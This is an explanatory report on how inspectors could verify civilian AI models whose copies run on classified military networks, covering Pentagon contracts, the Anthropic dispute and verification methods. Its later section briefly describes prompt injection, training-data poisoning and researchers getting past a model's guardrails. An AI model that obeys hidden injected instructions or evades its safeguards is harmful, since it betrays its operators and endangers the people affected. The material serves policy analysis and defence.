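# Verifying civilian AI models when the same models run on classified military networks

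## How does one AI model end up in both public products and classified networks?

AI companies now sell models to both the public and armed forces, and the two products often begin as the same trained model. This complicates verification, the process by which one party gains justified confidence that another is keeping agreed rules. If states agreed to limit civilian AI development, or to check new models for dangerous abilities, inspectors would want to examine how companies train their models and what the finished models can do. A government could object that the same model also runs on its classified military networks, and that an inspection would reveal sensitive information.

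No such agreement exists yet, and the Pentagon is not asking for one. In September 2026 its top AI official answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026). That objection to stopping alone has much less force against a limit that rivals also accept and that each side can check, so much depends on whether checking is possible when one model serves both civilian and military purposes.

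### From the training run to the classified network

A large AI model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer starts with nearly random weights and uses a program to adjust them repeatedly, so that the model gets better at predicting huge quantities of text and other data. This process, called a training run, often lasts months and uses many thousands of specialised chips in a commercial data centre. Developers measure its size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

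The training run produces a base model, which has learned about language, computer code and whatever else was in its data, but is not yet much use as an assistant. The company then does post-training, which consists of later and usually smaller rounds of training on example conversations, graded answers and practice tasks. Post-training adjusts the base model's weights, building on its existing abilities, and shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. The company releases the resulting model either by letting customers send requests to servers it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

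An AI company can supply the military by copying the weights of its commercial model, without a second training run. A military version is a copy of a commercial model, altered or not, that runs on a classified network. The branching point is when one set of weights becomes two and the company or its customer begins to change the civilian and military versions separately.

How much the civilian and military versions have in common depends on when the company copies the model. If it copies the finished commercial model, the weights are identical, and the military version differs only in its filters, its terms of use, and the databases it can access. If the company makes the copy before post-training is complete, it can give military users a model that has the same base but behaves differently. Either copy can also be trained further after delivery, on data that civilian users will never see.

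A classified network is a government computer system that is not connected to the public internet and is approved to hold secret information. The Pentagon grades its computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest grade for sensitive but unclassified material. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is above it. Military staff use these classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*.

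Anthropic's general-purpose model, Claude, is the best-documented example of a model moving from public products to classified networks, because a judge set out the undisputed facts in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a group of Anthropic models for national security customers, through the platforms of partner companies. Anthropic first had to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, which took 18 months of vetting.

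To put a model on a military system, Anthropic only hands it over to the department or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the department then run their own security tests and evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Once the model is in place, it is static. Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users type into it. Because the company cannot patch the model as software firms patch a program, it has to train a new one, deliver it and wait while the testing starts again.

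A model on its own only returns text or other output. It gains a military function when the operator connects it to military data and tools, as the Pentagon did with the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for identifying targets. Connecting a model in this way need involve little change to its weights, so the same file that drafts a customer's emails can sort through surveillance reports when an operator supplies them.

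### The Pentagon and its suppliers

The present arrangements date from July 2025, when the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to help it adopt advanced AI. Each received a contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). The announcement gave few details. The Intercept later sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted.

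The records describe something closer than a sale of software. All four companies agreed to provide their best language models and to brief the Pentagon on the performance of those models and on what they expected to come next. Information was to flow the other way as well. The companies could receive test datasets built around military uses, and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". The contracts look forward to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day.)

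That phrase about refinement is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for verification. If the companies refined only the copies they had set aside for the military, then all the work before the branching point was purely civilian. But a company might also use what it learned from the Pentagon to train its next base model. Military information would then have influenced the civilian product before any copy existed, and a government would have a reason to claim secrecy over the main training run too. The released text does not show which happened, though there is a partial answer for ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the department. Material that users enter into it stays in its own environment and is not used for training, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

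ChatGPT Mil runs on GenAI.mil, the platform through which most Pentagon staff use these models. The department launched it in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model available. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that its model would be added, but ChatGPT Mil did not arrive until 31 August, the same day as xAI's Grok. Graham reported that by September the platform had more than two million users in a single week.

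However, GenAI.mil is not a classified network. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new models are cleared for Impact Level 5, and that a person familiar with OpenAI's work mentioned filling out travel forms as one use. So a very large part of what could be called military use of AI involves no classified information. A government that withheld a model from inspectors because soldiers use it would have a far weaker case than one that cited Maven.

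For some time, Anthropic was the only major supplier of AI models on the classified networks, where its models were available through third parties. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. A memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

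Its competitors moved in quickly. OpenAI's contract amendment for classified work is dated 27 February, the day of the break. In May the Department of War (a name the department has used since a 2025 executive order) published *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which listed eight companies that would deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several are on the list at least as much for chips or cloud computing as for their own models.

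On 10 September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest was on track to move by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months before. His figures were rough spoken estimates. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) also reports that Michael conceded the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. The episode suggests that a military can replace a model, but that doing so takes most of a year. If a government ever gave inspectors a list of the commercial models its military uses, the list would soon be out of date.

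The litigation is unresolved. On 27 August, the California court found that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled for the government on 25 September, which Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) treats as a victory for the president. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. That request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case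 Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### Practice outside the United States

Much is public about the American arrangements, largely because a public-records lawsuit and a dispute with a supplier forced the release of documents. No similar events have forced disclosures from other governments, so any account of the subject will rely heavily on American examples. But the underlying problem does not depend on American contracts. C4ISRNet reported in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI systems for defence.

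That is a looser connection than the one between Claude and Claude Gov. A common way to train one model with another is to collect the stronger model's answers and use them as training data. If the Chinese researchers did this, they copied no weights from one model to the other. An inspector who compared the two sets of weights would see two separate models with no branching point, even though one was trained on the other's answers.

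If a model's weights are openly published, any defence ministry can download it without a contract, move it to a classified network and modify it there, and the developer may never find out. The Pentagon's list of suppliers includes Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI. If the Pentagon runs one of Reflection's published models unchanged, the military version is the same file that the public can download.

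### How far the military versions differ

The California court's order compares the protections on the commercial Claude model with those on Claude Gov. The commercial model has three layers: training that makes it follow human intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the only safeguard is a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was also more permissive. It allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

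The commercial and government versions of Claude also behave differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and the court contrasts this with the tailored Claude Gov. The tailoring presumably includes separate post-training, but the undisputed facts do not establish how much, or at what stage Anthropic made the copy.

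OpenAI describes a rather different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. Its classified deployment runs only in the cloud, and the company itself operates the surrounding safety systems, including classifiers, which are programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI can update them after delivery. It also undertakes not to supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. The February amendment that The Intercept obtained provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, at combatant commands among other places, while its section on "System Oversight" is blacked out from beginning to end. (Draft papers in the same release contain a request for a model that seldom refuses; OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the final contract has no such provision.)

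Anthropic's staff could describe to inspectors the model they delivered but would not know what happened to it afterwards. Some of OpenAI's staff would know much more, but the law would forbid them to tell inspectors anything classified.

There is less evidence about the others. The official description of Grok for Government in the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and persistent projects. These are product features, and they don't show whether anyone has changed the model's weights. Sometimes the system around the model accounts for most of the difference users notice. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil couldn't access the official's inbox or be used to build agents (programs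 in which a model carries out tasks by itself).

No company appears to have published a measure of how far the weights of its military version have moved from those of the commercial one, which is the comparison inspectors would most want. The amount of computation and the data used in the separate training are also not public. Later amendments to the 2025 contracts add new items for delivery, but the government has redacted the items' descriptions, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality.

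The gap between the versions may also soon widen. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military-specific versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models had read classified documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them. According to The Decoder's summary of the plan, a copy of the commercial model would be trained on the data inside an accredited data centre, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and only company staff with security clearances could enter. The department planned to test the method on unclassified data first. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* relays a warning that this brings its own security risks, because intelligence such as surveillance reports would become part of the model.

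After training of that kind, the weights could hold secrets, and a government would have an obvious reason to keep the altered copy away from foreign inspectors. The original would be unchanged and still in public use in a commercial data centre.

Civilian inspectors would ask to see this original file, which a private company produced in a civilian training run and now sells access to by subscription. The defence ministry has an interest in keeping it secret, because the same file, perhaps with some later changes, is also part of a system that helps to plan missions and pick out targets. An adversary who studied the file closely might learn how that system behaves.

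## What would inspectors need to check, and which parts are secret?

Whether an inspection endangers military secrets depends largely on what inspectors must confirm, and published proposals differ considerably on this. The draft treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the most demanding. It would have states accept continuous on-site checks of how data centres use their chips. Inspectors could order reruns of declared computations to see whether the results matched, and operators would have to power off chips wherever the checks gave too little assurance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, describes three aims in its *Summary* (2026) of a longer paper by Scher and Thiergart: tracking where AI chips are, checking that nobody is using them for large-scale training,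 and certifying the results of tests on models.

For a single civilian model, demands like these come down to four claims that the developer might have to prove:

- how large the training run was;
- what data and methods went into it;
- that the weights shown to inspectors are the ones the run produced;
- what the model can do.

### An invented example: Model M

A company trains Model M on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at most, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so on average they manage 40 per cent of that rate. This percentage is the utilisation. The training compute follows from four numbers:

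compute = chips × rate per chip × utilisation × seconds

Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so Model M took 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 30 times the roughly 10^25 FLOP that *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives for the most powerful models of 2024. On the last day, the model branches into public and military versions, and each then gets its own post-training.

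Inspectors could count the chips, look up their rated speed and check the dates. Utilisation is much harder to establish from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the work and the hardware, and that training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent. If Model M had run at 50 per cent, its compute would have been 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The gap between the two figures is almost eight times the compute of a leading 2024 training run. An agreement would also have to define which operations count, because chips often repeat a calculation when that is quicker than fetching the stored result.

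### Who holds the evidence, and whose secret it is

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | Kind of secret | Before or after the branching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the training run | Number and type of chips, dates, power readings, job records | Data-centre owner, developer | Commercial; also military if the site does classified work | Before |
| Data and methods | Training data, code, settings | Developer, data suppliers | Commercial; also military if a defence ministry contributed | Before, except for each version's post-training |
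| The weights came from that run | Final weights, snapshots saved during training, fingerprints of these files | Developer, cloud host | Both, once the same file runs on a classified network | Before, for the base model |
| What the model can do | Access to the model, test questions, test results | Developer and outside testers; defence ministry for its own version | Mainly commercial for the public version, military for the military version | Partly before; each version also needs its own tests |

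The size of the run is the least sensitive of the four. An adversary could learn very little about how Model M works from a figure of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Baker and colleagues also consider a list of who owns which chips less sensitive than a record of what the chips did. In theory an enemy could use such a list to choose targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Inspectors could confirm the size of the run by calculating it from the model's design and the amount of training data, but companies guard both closely. Chip accounting, which compares the chip time available with the work declared, relies more on physical evidence.

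Training data and methods are more serious commercial secrets because a rival who learned them could train a similar model. They may also be partly military secrets if the company used a defence ministry's test data or briefings in the main training run.

Even without secrecy, a ban on training with a small, dangerous set of data, such as certain biological sequences, would be hard to police. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for large-scale computing, and they say these methods might support a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it.

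The file that holds Model M's weights contains both commercial and military secrets. A competitor who copied it would have the company's product, and a foreign intelligence service would have the model that the defence ministry is running, or at least its starting point, and nobody could undo the theft. Inspectors can establish where the weights came from without keeping a copy of the file. The developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short digital fingerprint that can later prove the file has not changed without revealing its contents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes how a verifier can replay parts of a run from saved snapshots.

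Baker and colleagues give several reasons why inspectors could not rely on a subscription to test what the public version of Model M can do. Testing the public product reveals nothing about uses that the developer keeps private. A dishonest developer might recognise the inspectors' questions or internet addresses and give them specially prepared answers. And if the model did something dangerous, the inspectors could not tell whether its safeguards were too weak or whether someone had trained them away.

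Inspectors also need to keep some of their test questions secret, because a developer who knows them can prepare a model to pass. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends that states develop their own tests and keep at least some parts of them hidden. The developer may have no test results to hand over for the military version if, as with Claude, others ran the tests.

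### What changes at the branching point

By the last day of Model M's training, evidence already exists of the run's size, data and methods, and of the base model's origin. Little of this evidence need be military. A government could object that military data went into the run, or that the data centre also did classified work, and inspectors could ask it to support either objection with facts about that run. It could also object that the military now uses the finished model. This objection is different because it would make the training records sensitive after the fact, even though nothing in them had changed.

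Activity after the branching point is more clearly military, including any training on classified documents and the questions that defence ministry staff type in. None of this affects how much computation produced the base model. If the ministry trained its copy on 1,000 chips for a week, at the same speed and utilisation as before, it would add about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original run.

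Claims about what a model can do are hard to separate into public and secret parts. A small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards or teach it a specialised skill, so good test results for the public version don't establish that the military version is safe. This matters if the agreement covers every model a country has. If it covers only civilian models, inspectors need the military version's results only when someone proposes to use that version for civilian purposes.

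Inspectors also need to check less if the agreement covers only development. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can verify that a state has not carried out a forbidden kind of training without checking the details of everything else its chips do. They need to know how much computing power goes to development and how much to other purposes, and then they can examine the development. A ministry could in principle use its version of Model M without disclosing its queries. The weakness of this approach is that developers increasingly use models to write training data for other models, which blurs the line between using a model and developing one.

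### Six layers for checking a state that might cheat

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the American research institute RAND, assume that the developer, chip maker, cloud company and government may all be working together to deceive the inspectors. They also assume that the inspectors may be trying to steal what they see. The verification methods therefore have to work against a determined state while keeping models, data and code confidential. Their definition of confidentiality explicitly includes state secrets as well as corporate ones.

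Inspectors check that a developer has accurately described its declared uses of computing power, and that those uses follow the rules. Then they check that known data centres have not done any large undeclared computing, and that there are no hidden data centres. For Model M, the first check covers its size, data and origin, and the second covers its abilities. Even if the company proved all four claims about Model M, it could still have trained another model in secret, so inspectors also need to search for undeclared computing.

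A "layer" is a set of similar methods that could in principle do all these jobs by itself. There are six layers, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the other five.

One layer relies on security features built into AI chips. A chip can be designed to run only approved system software, which signs a record of what the chip has computed. A related feature, Confidential Computing, runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. This layer gives the most direct view of what chips do, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such security features. In 2024, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own versions and those of its rival AMD. If the chips already in use proved too insecure,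 replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Two more layers use separate devices attached to the chips. Network taps copy data that the chips exchange, and analysts compare it with what the declared work should have produced. The taps copy only a sample because a single tap could fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds or less. Sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which inspectors use to estimate how much work the chips have done. Either device could contain hidden spying equipment, so both sides would need to examine the design and take some of the devices apart. Adding these devices to existing chips is cheaper than replacing the chips, but the results are less precise.

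The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary national intelligence work, all of which depend on people. Large training projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. To stop an employer from identifying informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control. It is unclear whether this would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and the teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

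Whether the technical layers stay secret depends on where they are analyzed. The developer loads its weights, data and code into a computer that both sides have secured. The inspectors supply and guard the machines, while the inspected party controls everyone and everything that leaves the room. An agreed program runs the tests and releases very little, at minimum a single yes or no. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an answer that short cannot contain them.

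### How ready these methods are

Baker and colleagues give no dates for when the methods will be available, but they expect those that rely on people to be ready first. They say the chip and device layers "will likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress. In early 2025, most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no work.

In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They think separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas new chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful part of the world's supply. These are expert judgements about equipment that nobody has yet used at this scale, and the five years begin only when governments have the political will to start.

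More recently, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip or server. Inspectors would record a time-stamped fingerprint of everything that passed through, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This could avoid some of the difficulty of attaching taps to the fastest links between chips. It also has an advantage for a military operator, because a fingerprint does not disclose the message, although the later comparison would still need a secure place.

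### What they say about military computing

Baker and colleagues say little about military computing and do not set out a separate scheme for classified data centres. One of their sample rules would restrict large models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the weapons data used to train them, though they note that small models may be good enough for narrow military tasks. They recognise that the data kept for inspection could include classified intelligence, and suggest letting the data's owner keep its own logs and submit them on request, storing the logs in the owner's country, and deleting them after a short period, perhaps days.

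The argument that a secure computer can check military data as safely as commercial data, because it reveals only a yes or no, is more persuasive for Model M's main training run than for a classified network. Most of the secrets in the training run belong to a company, which might accept a small risk of a leak in return for permission to sell its product. A defence ministry has much more to lose, and Baker and colleagues document how often the hardware fails. The verification layers closest to ready suit a classified network least, because staff with security clearances cannot legally tell a foreign inspector what they know. Those layers could work quite well with the civilian staff who trained the base model.

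Another limit is that Baker and colleagues concentrate on computing that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. The ministry's week of extra training on 1,000 chips would fall far below that, so their methods would not necessarily detect it. This removes one source of conflict with the military, but it also leaves inspectors unaware of how the military version has changed.

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. They see the central political problem as a conflict between verification and security, because the openness a state needs to prove it is keeping an agreement may make it less secure. They propose research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. They also recommend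 that governments avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, which they could start doing now. They expect only limited verification of detailed rules for AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

### Ten methods, by the access they need

In an earlier paper on the same problem, Wasil and colleagues (2024) sort verification methods by whose permission inspectors would need. The paper covers two kinds of violation, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres.

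| Permission needed | Methods | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Underground sites, disguised power use, shell companies, older or home-made chips |
| The suspected state admits inspectors | Inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers | Falsified logs, concealed code or equipment, work by an unregistered organisation |
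| Chip makers build in new features | Tracking chips' location, automatic reports of forbidden use | False locations, modified chips or software |

The five methods that need no permission still work when a government declares a site secret, unless it also hides the site, but most are crude. A satellite image or a customs record may show that a building could hold 100,000 chips, but not whether the chips trained Model M or forecast the weather. Whistleblowers might know, but Baker and colleagues argue that a whistleblower programme works much better when the state cooperates, for example by allowing the regular visits.

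Evidence about data and methods comes mainly from inspections of developers, where staff answer questions and inspectors may review code and training records. Wasil and colleagues leave the verification of tests on finished models to future research, so the methods they list are best at verifying the size of a training run and reveal little about where weights came from or what a model can do. They sensibly suggest that inspectors might have enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see what tasks the chips were performing.

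*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, including those of Baker, Harack and Wasil and their colleagues. It finds that the proposals pay more attention to supervising known sites than to finding hidden ones, and that finding hidden sites fails first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Model M used ten times that number of chips. A satellite would probably find them if they were all at one site, but might miss them if the company had spread them over 20.

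A classified data centre may be visible from space but closed to inspectors. The uninspected share is the part of a country's AI chips that inspectors may not examine because it does classified work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Model M's training run uses 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of that total. A government that kept inspectors out of sites holding 2 per cent of the world's chips would have enough for four training runs of that size at once.

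## Does opening a civilian model to inspection reveal military capability?

No government appears to have published a full argument that foreign inspection of a civilian AI model would expose its armed forces. Officials have voiced parts of the case, and scholars have inferred others from older arms-control disputes. At its strongest, it consists of five claims:

- tests of the base model would show a rival what the military version can do;
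- weaknesses that inspectors found in the civilian version might also exist in the military one;
- records of chip use would show how fast a country can mobilise computing power, and where it does secret work;
- facts that are harmless one at a time would add up to a secret;
- the more people had access to the weights, the likelier it would be that someone stole them.

### What test results give away

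Suppose inspectors tested Model M, the invented model from the previous section, and found that it could break into well-defended computer systems without human help. A rival that saw the result would know that the defence ministry had at least the basis for that ability, because the ministry's copy started from the same weights. The rival could then strengthen its defences or speed up its own programme.

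American policy already treats some test results of this kind as secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified process to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". That month, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, to pause publishing its reviews of models, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

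However, the order does not cite a fear of exposing military capability, and the instruction to CAISI reportedly arose from concern that people would misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House has also withheld the unclassified framework under which companies submit models for review, and it did not respond when Semafor asked why. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) would say only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

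The military argument is therefore an inference, but Anthropic's Mythos model makes it a reasonable one. An American official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had already told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours. A rival who saw a result like that would learn about American defences as well as American means of attack.

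A foreign intelligence service can already buy a subscription to a public model and question it at length. If the developer has published the weights, the service can also remove the safeguards and run its tests in private. The United States tests Chinese models in a similar way, without needing inspectors' access. CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including their security vulnerabilities, as Senator Ted Budd noted in a letter to the White House objecting to the new restrictions (Budd (2026)).

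More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, a rival could estimate much of what Mythos can do by testing other models.

Inspecting the finished weights of a model that anyone can download reveals almost nothing new. Inspection reveals the most when the developer has not published the weights. Inspectors might see a model before its release, or one that the company never intends to sell. They might also test it without its safeguards, which would bring them closer to the military version, since a defence ministry may have asked for a model that refuses less. The government's concern about revealing military capability is therefore reasonable for closed models.

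Even for a closed model, a government could protect the sensitive part without hiding everything. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that some details of the American evaluations should be secret because attackers could use them, but sees no reason to withhold the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. An international inspectorate could similarly publish its rules and keep the details of a successful attack secret.

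### What belongs to the model and what belongs to the military

A test of Model M measures general skills. Most of what a rival would want to know about a military AI system lies elsewhere:

| Part of the system | What a rival could learn from it | Is it in the civilian model? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | General skill at coding, languages or image analysis | Yes |
| Military post-training | Which tasks the ministry cares about, and what its version will not refuse | No, if it took place after the branching point |
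| Data | What the intelligence services know, and how they know it | No, unless the company used it in the main training run |
| Tools | Which databases, sensors and weapons the model is connected to | No |
| Instructions | The rules and priorities that operators give the model | No |
| Plans | Where, when and how the armed forces intend to act | No |

When US Central Command used Claude through Maven, the targets came from military data. Someone testing the commercial version could have learned that Claude was good at sorting through reports, but not which reports the military had or what it planned to bomb.

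How much this distinction protects depends on the task. Target selection relies heavily on secret data, so the base model's score reveals little about how well a particular army selects targets. Finding flaws in widely used software needs much less secret information, so the base model may supply most of the military capability, and a good test of the model comes close to testing that capability. This is probably why the American order classifies assessments of cyber capabilities in particular.

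### Weaknesses that both versions might share

A rival might care more about how to make the military version fail than about what it does well. One method is prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an intercepted message, and the model obeys it. Another is data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave later. Budd names both as ways that hostile states could disrupt American technology. In his letter, he still asks the administration to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible, because this helps researchers and companies find problems.

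Some weaknesses in the civilian version probably carry over to the military one. Both versions inherit the base model, so anything planted in its training data may survive in each. Researchers have also found repeatedly that inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model often fool others, even some that were trained separately. This transfer is unreliable, however, and a flaw in the civilian version's filters or post-training may not exist in the military version. No company appears to have published a comparison of the two.

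An episode in June 2026 shows how officials may react to such a flaw. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that researchers had found a way past the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 was a limited version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic made available only to a small group of users. The administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply, but said the concern did not justify the order.

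This is weak evidence that the flaw carried over to Mythos. Someone who got past Fable's guardrails might have reached abilities the guardrails were meant to block, and that would have worried officials even if Mythos had no such flaw.

A weakness shared by the civilian and military versions could do more harm on a classified network than in the public product, because the developer may be unable to fix it there. Anthropic, for instance, could not patch its models on Pentagon systems. An attacker would still need to get a harmful input onto the closed network, but could do so through intercepted messages if the model reads them.

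What inspectors could discover depends on their access. If they can only send questions and read answers, they have the same access as millions of customers, although they would use it with more skill and persistence. If they have the weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input will alter the output most, which makes the search for weaknesses far more efficient. The government therefore has a strong reason to stop inspectors from taking copies of the weights, and a weaker one to stop them from asking questions. It might even benefit from the questions if inspectors had to report any flaw to the developer first, because the developer could then fix it before somebody else found it.

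### What chip records show about a country

In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. To check such a declaration, monitors might ask for lists of chips, details of how they are connected, and records of how busy they are. Daley argues that monitors could learn from these how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national-security work.

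No official document appears to make this argument about AI, but governments have made it about other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a British Admiralty paper of 1932 that opposed inspections because they might disclose stocks of war material. Some stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. The United States similarly worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

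What Model M's records would reveal depends heavily on how detailed they are. Suppose that, during a border crisis, the government borrowed 30,000 of the run's 100,000 chips for nine days. Hourly logs would show a rival when the government acted, how fast it moved and how much computing power it thought it needed. A single total for the whole run would show none of this, because the missing work would be 270,000 chip-days out of 9 million, or 3 per cent, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation. The argument is therefore a strong reason not to hand over detailed logs, but only a weak reason not to declare the size of the run.

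The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, makes a broader version of the objection (NIPP, 2026). It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, unlike weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and that the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. If so, an inventory of chips has strategic value even when none of them is used for military work. But companies announce many of their data centres, and satellites can detect the large ones. Inspection would make this public information more precise, and some of that precision may be unnecessary.

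Daley goes further and argues that facts can reveal more when combined. A series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who compared either with power use, satellite images, hiring and supply-chain movements might work out an undisclosed development schedule. A rival can also keep the data until better AI systems can analyse it.

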